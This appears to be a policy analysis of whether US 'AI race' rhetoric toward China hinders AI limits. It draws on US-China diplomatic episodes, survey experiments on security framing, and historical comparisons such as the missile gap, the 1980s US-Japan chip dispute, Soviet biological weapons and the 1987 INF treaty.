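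No separate November session seems to have been announced by early December. Officials may have met privately or counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. But the two governments were publicising similar meetings. On the day of the summit, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had first met on 13 November. If the AI dialogue had met and made progress, both sides had an obvious opportunity to mention it.

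Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen differ. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" and for more coordination on safety risks, but it mentions neither military decisions nor the dialogue. If we count only what both accounts contain, the leaders agreed on human control as a general principle. Neither government had explained how the pledge Bessent described would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

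If the dialogue has stalled, tighter US chip rules could explain it without any role for rhetoric. The Commerce Department tightened them three days before the leaders met. This did not disrupt the summit, so it did not prevent all contact, but it could have made Chinese officials less willing to share information about their models. That explanation will look weaker if a session takes place after the Miami summit in December with the new rule still in force.

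### Talking and accepting limits

None of these meetings has produced a binding limit on what either country may build. The incident channel lets one government warn the other. An exchange of testing methods could make both countries' models safer without slowing their development. The pledges on human control describe how militaries should use AI, but neither government has offered to let the other verify its compliance.

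The seven episodes alone can't show whether rhetoric prevents limits, because comparing cases can reveal a cause only when the outcome varies. Here the outcome was the same every time, whether the rhetoric was mild, as in Geneva, or loud, as in Washington, and during both a tariff war and a truce. An arms control sceptic and a critic of race rhetoric could each cite all seven episodes as support for their view.

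Polite language between governments would probably not be enough to produce limits. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event covered by China Daily that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage. He said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. Both obstacles would remain if American officials stopped talking about a race. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought the best near-term result would fall "short of cooperation".

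The race argument is nonetheless more relevant to limits on AI than to talks. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes how speeding up could become the reasonable choice for both sides if each assumes that any restraint will let the other move ahead. A government that thinks this way can still attend talks, as long as it isn't asked to hold back.

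In September, Trump said he was resisting new guardrails to preserve American leadership. A sceptic can answer that this was a real interest, which he would have had without any rhetoric about a race. He also claimed that leaving AI alone was "China's position also", although Xi was urging safeguards that day. Washington could have tested Beijing's position by asking it to name a limit it would accept and let outsiders verify. If Beijing had refused, the rivalry or the difficulty of verification would be enough to explain the result. If Beijing had made a serious offer and Trump had rejected it to stay ahead, critics of race rhetoric would have a much stronger case than they can make from the Geneva talks.

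## Experiments on how publics and experts respond to security framing

In most of the comparisons so far, the rivalry could have changed along with the rhetoric. A survey experiment avoids this problem. Suppose a pollster picks half of 2,000 respondents at random, shows them a speech about beating China at AI, and then asks all 2,000 about military spending. Both halves answer in the same week and have seen the same news about the rivalry, so any difference between their answers comes from the speech or from chance. In the earlier invented example, where rhetoric was *S* = *R* + *u*, this amounts to setting *u* by coin toss.

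An experiment measures only the effect of one more speech, a few minutes later, on people who have already heard many. Ten years of speeches could have a much larger effect, or the effect of one speech could fade within days. A change in opinion also need not change policy. If a message raised support for military AI from 50% to 55%, the officials who write the Pentagon's budget request might not notice.

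### An early test that told everyone about the race

In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report, Zhang and Dafoe tested three messages, each a short news article, in a survey of 2,000 Americans. A control group read no article.

| Article | Argument | Person quoted | Clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | The US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | None |
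| Risks of an arms race | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Elon Musk | Less support for military AI |
| Common humanity | The same warning, with an appeal to use AI for everyone's good | Stephen Hawking | None |

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that worsens the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that means giving up some advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both, and the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05. Many respondents evidently did not see racing and cooperating as alternatives, although race rhetoric presents them that way.

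Zhang and Dafoe report that the article on the risks of an arms race lowered agreement with military investment by 27%. They don't explain what the percentage is of, but it is not the share of readers who changed their minds. The figure seems most likely to mean a fall of 0.27 points on the agreement scale, which is about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring answers. Such a scale has no natural zero, so the size of a percentage change depends on how the answers are numbered. If answers run from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, and the control group averages 0.5, a 27% fall is about 0.14 points, while a fall of 0.27 points is 54%. If the same answers are numbered from 1 to 5, the average becomes 3.5 and a fall of 0.27 points is only 8%.

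It was also the only clear effect out of six, as each of the three articles was tested on two statements. If no article had any effect and the six tests were independent, there would still be a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. The Hawking article adds to the doubt, because it carried much the same warning about war and had little effect. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking, or the result may be partly luck.

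The bigger problem for this dispute is that all four groups, including the control group, first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning", with the US and China spending billions on autonomous weapons, surveillance and the like. The result for the nationalist article therefore shows only that a call to stay ahead adds little once people have heard that a race is under way. Because every group heard about the race, the experiment cannot show whether hearing about it had a large effect or none.

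A better experiment would vary the language and the rival separately. One group would read a plain account of China's progress in AI, and another would read the same facts presented as a race that America must win. Two more groups would read the same texts with France in place of China. If race language raised support for military spending by ten points when the rival was China and by two when it was France, the rhetoric would be amplifying the effect of the rivalry. If it added ten points in both cases, its effect would not depend on the rivalry. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Americans have heard for years about a race with China and never about one with France.

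### Whether frightened people support tough measures

In 2017 Stéphane Baele and Catarina Thomson proposed an experimental agenda for securitization research. Researchers could show different people different securitizing moves and measure acceptance directly, instead of inferring it from later events.

In the doctoral thesis *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies*, McGillen (2021) ran four experiments on how emotion affects acceptance of security messages. McGillen measured acceptance by how serious people thought the threat was and how much they supported a security response. Messages worked best when they first raised fear and then reduced it, as a speaker can do by describing a danger and then a convincing remedy. When a message left people frightened, they reacted more defensively and were less inclined to accept the threat or the response. However, McGillen could randomly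 assign messages but not feelings, so the people whose fear subsided may have been more willing to support a response anyway.

Race rhetoric sometimes includes a plan along with the warning about China. The letter to Trump that Alexandr Wang ran as an advertisement in January 2025 warned of China's surging AI and, as Transformer notes, offered a five-point plan to win. Members of Congress often give only the warning. In *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, Mollenkamp quotes Representative Blake Moore, a Republican, who worried at a hearing that "we just keep saying it" without having strategies. If McGillen's results carry over, Wang's letter should persuade more people than a warning alone, and a study that counts the two as equivalent will miss the difference.

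People can also believe a threat is real and still reject the measures meant to deal with it. In *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists*, Bulman (2022) studied American views of the tariffs that Trump imposed on China from 2018. Bulman says Trump first presented trade with China as unfair, and his administration made it a security matter only after Mike Pompeo and John Bolton took over foreign policy in spring 2018. The share of Americans who called China their country's greatest enemy rose from 11% in 2018 to 45% in 2021. But people who saw a new Cold War, or worried that one could lead to armed conflict, were more likely to say they had turned against the tariffs. Bulman thinks they saw trade as a way to prevent war.

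Bulman's study includes an experiment on 1,015 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A randomly chosen group read that countries which trade more are less likely to fight each other, so the experiment tested a message about trade and peace rather than a security message. Reading it made people more likely to agree that trade with China prevents conflict, although it had little effect on those who already saw a Cold War with China. Respondents answered the tariff questions before anyone read the text, so the finding that worried people turned against tariffs is only a correlation. That finding also depends on people remembering in late 2021 what they had thought in 2018.

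Warnings about China may win more support for chip controls than for general tariffs. Bulman cites an experiment by Carnegie and Gaikwad in which respondents became less supportive of trade when they read that it would strengthen an adversary's armed forces. American officials make this argument about advanced chips, but it would be hard to make about ordinary goods such as washing machines.

### Experts who had to give their names

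*Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) studied people closer to policy. In 2023 Cerny and Truex emailed 7,841 people connected to 102 American think tanks and similar organisations, and 495 completed the survey, a response rate of 6.3%. They also interviewed 55 foreign-policy professionals. The survey assigned half the respondents to type their names before answering questions about China and let the rest answer anonymously. If Washington's experts pretend to be more hawkish than they are, the named group should have given tougher answers.

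For the most part, having to give their names made no clear difference to respondents' answers, including on an index of support for confrontational policies. The closest to an exception was whether China is an enemy, on which the named group scored 0.27 points higher. The draft gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.036 to 0.500, which includes zero. But an interval starting at +0.036 would be centred on the estimate, so the minus sign may be a typo and there may be a small overall effect. Cerny and Truex had also predicted that junior staff would feel the most pressure to conform, but senior people were the ones who became more hostile to China when they had to give their names.

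The most striking result came from the 108 respondents who said at the end of the survey that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Among these, the named respondents were more hawkish than the anonymous ones by roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. For example, they were more likely to call China an enemy and to want American forces to defend Taiwan.

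Because the question about pressure came last, giving a name may have changed who answered yes. Suppose that naming changes nobody's answers about China, and that 40 people in each group have felt pressure: ten hawks who score 4 and thirty doves who score 2. In the anonymous group, all 40 admit to the pressure, and their average score is 2.5. In the named group, half the doves don't admit to it, because doing so would suggest that their views are unpopular. The remaining ten hawks and fifteen doves average 2.8. Among people who report pressure, the named group therefore looks 0.3 points more hawkish, which is about the size of the reported effect.

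Cerny and Truex could have avoided this by asking about pressure before asking for names. A partial check is still possible. If giving their names made people hide the pressure, respondents who gave them should have reported it less often than those who didn't.

About a tenth of the sample quit the survey when it asked for their names, and people with friendlier views of China were more likely to quit. Cerny and Truex argue that this pushes their estimates towards zero, which could be right if the people who quit would have changed their answers most. But losing doves only from the group asked for names also makes that group look more hawkish. Cerny and Truex call the subgroup estimates exploratory, and these estimates are best treated as a reason to repeat the experiment with the questions in a different order.

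The experiment may also understate the pressure in Washington, because only researchers at Princeton and the Carter Center received participants' names. Participants with dovish views have less to fear from these researchers than from a future government employer.

### Making a mild proposal sound tough

The interviews suggest that few experts lie about their views. More often they borrow the language of threat to be more persuasive, which Cerny and Truex call discourse mirroring. One interviewee first tells officials that protecting national security is the priority, then disagrees about how to do it. Another compared this to marriage, where it helps to repeat your spouse's point before making your own. Some organisations had stopped using the word "engagement" because it would mark them as marginal. The hawks said they had no need to borrow the doves' language.

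Because of mirroring, hawkish language is a poor guide to hawkish opinion. One interviewee guessed that colleagues who are really a five on a ten-point hawkishness scale talk about China as if they were a seven. In the anonymous half of the survey, after weighting for party, 34% agreed that the US must act quickly to contain China or risk its own security, while 43% disagreed. About 78% wanted the two governments to cooperate on shared concerns.

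Even so, mirroring could affect policy. If everyone begins with the threat, people may think the rest of Washington is more hawkish than it is, and drop proposals that many of their colleagues would privately support. Cerny and Truex suspect that this happens but say it is hard to prove. Such self-censorship would be a form of the silencing that Goddard and Krebs described.

The evidence for such silencing is mixed. Of 75 survey respondents who described the pressure they had seen, 60 described pressure to be more critical of China. But most interviewees felt able to say what they thought, and several rejected the word "groupthink", pointing to open fights between the White House and Congress. Others recalled that hawks felt marginalised when Washington favoured free trade with China. That suggests experts adapt to the prevailing policy. If so, some of the hawkish talk results from the policy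 rather than causing it.

The survey and interviews were about China policy in general, so they don't establish whether experts on AI do the same. Samm Sacks's remark about the word China getting things done in Washington suggests that some do.

### Recent experiments on AI

None of the following AI studies from 2025 and 2026 randomly assigned race rhetoric, but some bear on the dispute from other directions.

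In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Participants chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation about 12 percentage points more often than those that did the reverse, and Americans were among the strongest supporters of safety. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese participants preferred national rules.

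Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are protecting their countries' competitive positions. If so, American race rhetoric is not needed to explain their reluctance to accept international rules, because Chinese respondents were even more reluctant than Americans although their government talks less about winning a race. But Chinese citizens do hear other security language about AI, and the experiment did not vary that either.

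*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), based on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, reports the surprising finding that people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military use. Fear of AI might make people want their own military to have it, as a critic of security rhetoric would expect. But the survey measured people's existing attitudes and did not test the effect of making them more afraid, so some other difference between respondents could explain both answers.

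*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, varied incentives instead of opinions. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. They made unsafe choices because of fear of falling behind, their opponent's actions and their own early choices, and a taste for risk alone could not explain the results. This supports the view that rivals can race without security rhetoric. But the researchers had put the participants in a race and rewarded speed, and the two sides of the debate disagree about whether Washington and Beijing are in that position.

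### Warmer views of China

Recent polls show neither the colder views of China nor the lower support for regulating AI that one might expect if race rhetoric had persuaded the American public. *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) shows that 27% had a favourable opinion of China in March 2026, up from 14% in 2023. The share calling China an enemy fell from 42% in 2024 to 28% in January 2026. Kafura's *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* reports that more than half now support cooperation and engagement. The change is largest among the young. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* puts support for engagement in the youngest generation at 59% in 2025, up from 38% a year earlier.

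The rhetoric may still have had an effect despite these trends, because views might have warmed faster without it. Democrats account for most of the warming since 2025, and some of them may be reacting against Trump. Among Republicans, 44% still call China an enemy. Opinion can also move for reasons largely unrelated to AI. The share calling China an enemy fell by ten points between January and March 2022, but a year later it was higher than before the drop.

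Americans can also fear AI without fearing China's AI in particular. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Affordability vs. Accountability* appears alongside a survey in which half of Americans called AI a critical threat to the country's vital interests, and most said its benefits were not worth the risks. These attitudes are securitized in a sense, but they point towards restraint at home.

### Support for AI rules

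Support for regulation is broad. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found in August 2026 that 59% of respondents wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little.

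Some pollsters put the China argument to people directly. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on one such poll, paid for by a coalition of artists' groups that campaigns for AI rules. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority of whom preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead in AI.

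The China argument evidently did not persuade most voters, but the survey can't show how many it did persuade. If 55% supported stricter rules after hearing the argument and 80% would have supported them without any mention of China, the argument had a large effect but still failed to persuade a majority. If the figures were 55% and 57%, it had almost no effect. A pollster could measure the effect by leaving China out of the question for a random half of the sample.

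Voters do care about the U.S. lead in AI. A year earlier, the same polling firm had found majorities for keeping it and for slowing China down. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public agrees with the Action Plan about the importance of winning. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found weaker support, with 43% calling American leadership in AI extremely or very important and another 34% somewhat important. RAND's and Swartz's findings are compatible if RAND's respondents could favor the lead without giving anything up, whereas Swartz's had to choose.

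Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI, while 12% think the United States is. Years of warnings may not explain this gap, because Zhang and Dafoe's respondents already rated Chinese AI research slightly higher than American research long before the Action Plan.

### Voters or officials

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that tying AI leadership to national security creates a "nearly irresistible argument" against meaningful regulation. Most voters seem to resist this argument easily. The claim could still be true of officials, who make most of the decisions in this dispute. The Commerce Department can restrict chip sales without persuading the public, and the Pentagon has to convince the White House and Congress to get its funding.

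Officials also differ from voters, so experiments on the public may be a poor guide to how officials respond. For *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) surveyed 1,270 foreign-policy experts and 1,931 members of the public in December 2022 about China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad. Policymakers who had served under Bush, Obama or Trump rated the threat from it about 0.8 to 1.1 points higher on a 0-to-6 scale than think-tank researchers, academics or the public did. Officials may have believed the rhetoric more readily, or seen secret intelligence that justified their concern, or got their jobs because they already thought this way.

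Lin and Ralston also randomised which statement by China's foreign minister respondents read about. In one version he promised debt relief for African countries, in another he described benefits for everyone, and in a third he complained of American double standards. The promise of debt relief lowered the perceived threat among think-tank researchers by half a point. None of the statements reassured the policymakers, and the complaint made both them and the public feel slightly more threatened. Only 255 policymakers took part, split among four versions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on them. If the results apply to AI, Beijing's complaints about American chip controls may have some of the same effect on perceived threat as American race rhetoric, and offers that require China to give something up may reassure the experts who advise officials before they reassure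 the officials.

A similar gap exists within the public. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high incomes, university degrees and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. Most officials come from that group.

Voters still matter because politicians try to guess what they want. One of Cerny and Truex's interviewees said that being tough on China was the one safe position for a candidate in either party. A politician who believes this will talk about a race with China, and vote accordingly, even if few constituents care. Responsible Statecraft's *China hawks are losing the public opinion battle*, an advocacy article, argues that Washington has lost touch with the public and cites a poll in which only 3% said they worried about competition with China in their daily lives. But people who hardly think about China are unlikely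 to vote against a politician for being too tough on it, so their indifference leaves officials free to choose a tough policy or a softer one.

Researchers could test part of this by giving accurate poll results to a random half of congressional staff and comparing the advice each half then writes on an AI bill. They could not do the same for chip controls, because too few people write those rules for random assignment to balance the groups, and officials who handle classified material can't share their drafts with a survey team.

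## Comparing rivalries over earlier technologies

Researchers can't randomly assign rivals or security rhetoric to governments, but they can compare past disputes over new technologies. Some of these were between military rivals and others between allies, and the amount of security rhetoric varied. Comparing them can show what the rhetoric does without a military rivalry, and how rivals act without the rhetoric.

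### Choosing cases by rivalry and rhetoric

A researcher should choose cases by their rivalry and rhetoric before looking at their outcomes. Someone who starts from famous arms races will find alarm before most of them, just as the scholars Ruzicka criticised found a warning behind every exceptional measure. The Cold War can't show what happens without a military rival, because it involved one throughout. According to He and Heeks, the "AI cold war" comparison also comes largely from people who see AI as vital to national security and ideological competition.

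The table sorts some earlier disputes by these two features and gives the question each group can help answer.

| | Loud public alarm | Little public alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Military rivals | The "missile gap", 1957–61; US–Soviet relations in 1983. Does policy follow the alarm or the rival's real strength? | Soviet biological weapons after 1972; US–Soviet relations by 1987. Do rivals race without alarm, and do they agree more easily? |
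| Allies | The US and Japan over chips, 1980s. Does alarm work without a military rival? | The US and Western Europe over airliners, 1970s and 1980s. How much do governments spend anyway? |

With all four cells filled, a researcher can check whether rhetoric amplifies rivalry, as a survey could by replacing China with France. For example, alarmed rhetoric might add three points to a racing score between rivals but only one between allies. Without the bottom row, the researcher would see only the three-point increase and might expect the same effect everywhere.

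The rivalry between Airbus and Boeing belongs in the bottom right cell. From 1970 European governments lent Airbus billions to compete with Boeing, and the US government complained mainly about unfair trade. A 1992 agreement capped direct government support at 33% of the cost of developing a new airliner. Governments will evidently subsidise an advanced industry, and negotiate limits on the subsidies, without calling the other side a threat to national survival.

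Historical cases don't stay within one combination of rivalry and alarm as neatly as survey respondents stay in their assigned groups. The missile gap and the chip dispute are also well known partly because of how they turned out, so choosing them is not entirely independent of the outcome. A better study would list every large technology dispute since 1945, have people who don't know the results score the rivalry and the alarm, and pick cases at random from each combination.

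### The missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to the United States. A month later the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts advising President Eisenhower, warned in a secret report that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The committee recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, and newspapers soon reported its main conclusions. In August 1958 American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962, but in 1961 it had about four.

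Eisenhower turned down most of the committee's requests. He sped up some missile programmes, but defence spending rose only from $45 billion in the 1957 fiscal year to $48 billion in 1960, roughly in line with prices. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown him no large Soviet missile force, but the flights were secret, so he couldn't use them to calm the public. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Secrecy on both sides helped rhetoric about Soviet missiles to survive, whereas critics of AI race rhetoric say that the rhetoric causes secrecy.

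John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led analysts to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Kennedy's administration still settled on about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The historian Desmond Ball attributes that number to bargaining between the White House, Congress and an Air Force that wanted many more. Christopher Preble, another historian of the missile gap, stresses that talk of a gap appealed to voters worried about jobs and the economy.

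The alarm over Soviet missiles had little effect on the budget under Eisenhower, who had reason to doubt it. It may have had more effect by helping to elect Kennedy, who had promised to act. Even that is uncertain, because the 1961 Berlin crisis would have pushed up military spending anyway. Sputnik also complicates the case because it was a real and sudden advance in Soviet capability. Congress would probably have created NASA in 1958 even if every estimate of Soviet missiles had been accurate.

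One theory of arms races explains the start of the US missile buildup better than its continuation. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* argues that perceived threats cannot explain races on their own, because racing is expensive and both states should prefer to settle their disagreement first. It argues instead that states race because they are unsure about each other, and that racing reveals information. Americans were unsure about Soviet missiles in 1958, but satellites had removed much of that uncertainty by late 1961, and the United States kept building.

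### Chips from an ally

Japan has been a treaty ally of the United States since 1951, and by 1986 it had overtaken the United States in world sales of semiconductors. In 1985, American companies filed complaints accusing Japanese firms of selling memory chips below cost and of keeping foreign chips out of Japan. The two governments signed an agreement in September 1986 in which Japan promised to stop the below-cost sales. A side letter recorded the expectation that foreign companies would have over 20% of the Japanese market within five years, about twice their share at the time. In April 1987, President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods after deciding that Japan was not complying.

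Security language became prominent only after the agreement. In October 1986 the Japanese company Fujitsu announced that it would buy 80% of Fairchild, a pioneer of the American chip industry. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige objected, and Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. Fairchild already belonged to the French-controlled oil services firm Schlumberger, so foreign ownership alone cannot explain their objections. In February 1987 a Pentagon advisory panel warned that American forces relied on better electronics to offset their enemies' larger numbers, and would soon depend on foreign chips.

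These dates suggest that the warnings did not produce the 1986 agreement, which dealt with prices and market access. The warnings plausibly did help produce two later measures. Congress agreed to pay half the cost of Sematech, a research consortium of 14 American chip companies, through the Pentagon. In 1988 it also gave presidents the power to block foreign takeovers on national security grounds. Congress created this power during alarm about Japan, an ally, but a president first used it against a company from China, which later became a rival. In 1990 George H. W. Bush ordered a Chinese state company to sell an American maker of aircraft parts. No president formally used the power against a Japanese buyer until January 2025, when Joe Biden prohibited Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel.

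The effects were otherwise modest. Sematech received about $100 million a year in federal money, about 0.03% of the defence budget, until the funding ended in 1996 at the industry's request. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that the member companies cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, apparently because they shared work they would otherwise have duplicated. Neither government set out to arm against the other or to hide research from it. Many accounts credit the American recovery more to Intel's move from memory chips to microprocessors, and to new competition for Japan from South Korea, than to any US government action.

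The American warnings about Japanese chips in the 1980s show the effect of alarm about an ally during a military rivalry with the Soviet Union. They therefore can't fully test whether alarm needs a rivalry to have large effects, though they look like the best evidence that it does. The Pentagon panel cared about chips because of Soviet tanks and aircraft, and in 1987 Americans learned that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Without the Cold War, the warnings about Japan might have achieved even less. Any American case between 1947 and 1991 has the same limit as evidence, because the Cold War was under way.

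### A secret programme without public alarm

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In April 1972 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. The convention bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but has no system of inspection. Within two years the Soviet leadership had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories, to hide a weapons programme larger than the previous one. Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its height, and estimates for the whole programme go as high as about 60,000.

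Soviet leaders ran no public campaign about an American biological threat in these years, the height of détente. They did not need one, because they could give the orders in secret. Soviet officials denied the programme until after the Soviet Union collapsed. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

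Public alarm is therefore not necessary for racing or secrecy, but the case provides less evidence about whether private alarm is. Historians such as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that the country was behind in molecular biology and that the new science could produce weapons. Many officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating. Ovchinnikov's pitch was a securitizing move with a tiny audience, and it probably brought money to a field the Soviet state had neglected. Someone reading only *Pravda* would have missed it, and researchers who rely only on China's published AI plans could miss similar private appeals.

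Rivalry alone doesn't explain the Soviet biological weapons programme either. The United States was in the same rivalry, yet it gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union expanded its programme. Nixon's advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that keeping them might tempt poorer countries to develop their own. The Soviet government also had nuclear weapons but chose differently, so a full explanation has to include what its scientists wanted and how easily it could keep the programme secret.

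Researchers will also undercount cases of racing without rhetoric, like this one, unless they allow for how hard such cases are to find. Without speeches to reveal it, a quiet race comes to light only through an accident, a defector or an opened archive.

### From the "evil empire" to a treaty

Alarm in US–Soviet relations was loud early in Ronald Reagan's presidency and much quieter by its end. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles. In September Soviet fighters destroyed a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. On 23 November, after American medium-range missiles began to arrive in West Germany, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on limiting them. Moscow also objected to Reagan's language, but it had said for months that it would leave the talks if the missiles were deployed.

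In January 1984 Reagan gave a much more conciliatory speech. The two governments agreed a year later to resume talks, which opened on 12 March 1985, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. The softer language thus came first, then the talks, then Gorbachev's changes. The talks produced no limits until Gorbachev made concessions. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that any deal on medium-range missiles also restrict the Strategic Defense Initiative. On 8 December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and admitted each other's inspectors.

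Historians disagree about who or what deserves the credit. Beth Fischer argues that Reagan changed course before Gorbachev took power, partly because he feared an accidental nuclear war. Archie Brown gives most of the credit to Gorbachev and his ideas. Others point to the weak Soviet economy or the American build-up. The dates are consistent with softer language having helped to restart talks, and a new leader with different aims having made the treaty possible. That would match the difference between talks and binding limits in the AI record.

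American defence spending rose by a third while Reagan's tone was softening, from $210 billion in 1983 to $282 billion in 1987. Part of the rise was money the government had committed earlier, since new defence funding, adjusted for inflation, peaked in 1985. Congress then cut new funding, mainly because it was worried about the budget deficit. The high spending in 1987 makes it hard to treat that year's treaty as proof that gentler language ends a race.

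The case also weakens the claim that hostile rhetoric permanently prevents agreement. In November 1981, well before the "evil empire" speech, Reagan proposed scrapping all missiles of this kind, and the final treaty was close to that proposal. His reputation as a hawk may even have helped him get the treaty through the Senate, which approved it by 93 votes to 5.

### How closely the cases resemble AI

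| Case | Who made the technology | Could the other side count it? | Civilian market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Companies working for the government | Yes, once satellites could photograph it | Very small |
| Chips | Companies competing for customers | Yes, from sales | Very large |
| Biological weapons | State laboratories with civilian cover | No | Shared methods with vaccines and medicines |
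| 1987 treaty | State arsenals and military contractors | Yes, with inspectors | None |
| AI | Mostly companies competing for customers | Partly; test scores and data centres, but not military uses | Very large |

The US–Japan chip dispute resembles AI most closely in its economics. Private companies led the technology's development, had a financial interest in the warnings, and wanted different things from the government. Fairchild's managers wanted Fujitsu's money, while some of their competitors were glad to see the deal fail. Nvidia and Anthropic likewise disagree about selling chips to China. But Japan relied on the United States for its defence, which gave the US government influence that it doesn't have over China. Biological weapons are a better guide to verification, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look like one that makes weapons, and civilian and military data centres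 can look alike too. AI is hard to compare with these earlier cases because none of them combines a commercial technology with a military rival.

*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, distinguishes three kinds of race. In a latent race, states compete for resources such as chips, computing power and talent. In a conventional race, they compete in weapons. In an existential race, they believe that the survival of the nation or regime depends on winning. The thesis argues that AI has features of all three but is mainly a latent race. It also argues that latent races are the kind most closely associated with war, whereas existential races can give states a reason to cooperate.

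The four cases support the last point better than the one before it. Fear of nuclear war gave Reagan and Gorbachev a common interest in 1987. The chip dispute was a clear example of a latent race, yet nobody expected it to end in war, presumably because the two countries were allies. That suggests the kind of race matters less than who is in it. The thesis also concludes that calling the AI competition an arms race helps to create one. In the missile gap case, Kennedy's election gives this some support, but Eisenhower's budgets show that a government can hear the phrase for years without acting on it.

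### What the statistics on arms races show

Four cases are too few to establish how often anything happens. But political scientists have spent decades on a statistical question with the same structure, which is whether arms races make war more likely or rivalry produces both. Wars often follow arms races, but hostile states are more likely both to arm and to fight.

*Simple tests for arms races war* (2025), a teaching note with a fresh analysis of its own, collects the main results.

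| Study | Disputes in the data | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| *Simple tests*, 2025 | 2,324, all between strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Michael Wallace's result suggested that arms races almost always lead to war, but Paul Diehl couldn't reproduce it. Wallace had split each world war into many separate pairs of states, so each war counted many times, and his method may also have counted one-sided build-ups as races. The difference Diehl found between cases with and without arms races was small enough to be chance, though with only 13 arms races he could easily have missed a real effect. Susan Sample then tried several definitions and data sets and found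 a real link, but a much weaker one than Wallace's.

The last row bears most directly on rivalry, because every pair of states in it was already a strategic rival. Of the 95 disputes that followed a military build-up, 20 became wars, compared with about 8 expected if build-ups made no difference. The gap between the two rates is 13 percentage points, compared with 18 in Sample's data, which included pairs that were not rivals. The two analyses also differ in their years, countries and definitions, so rivalry may not explain the five-point difference.

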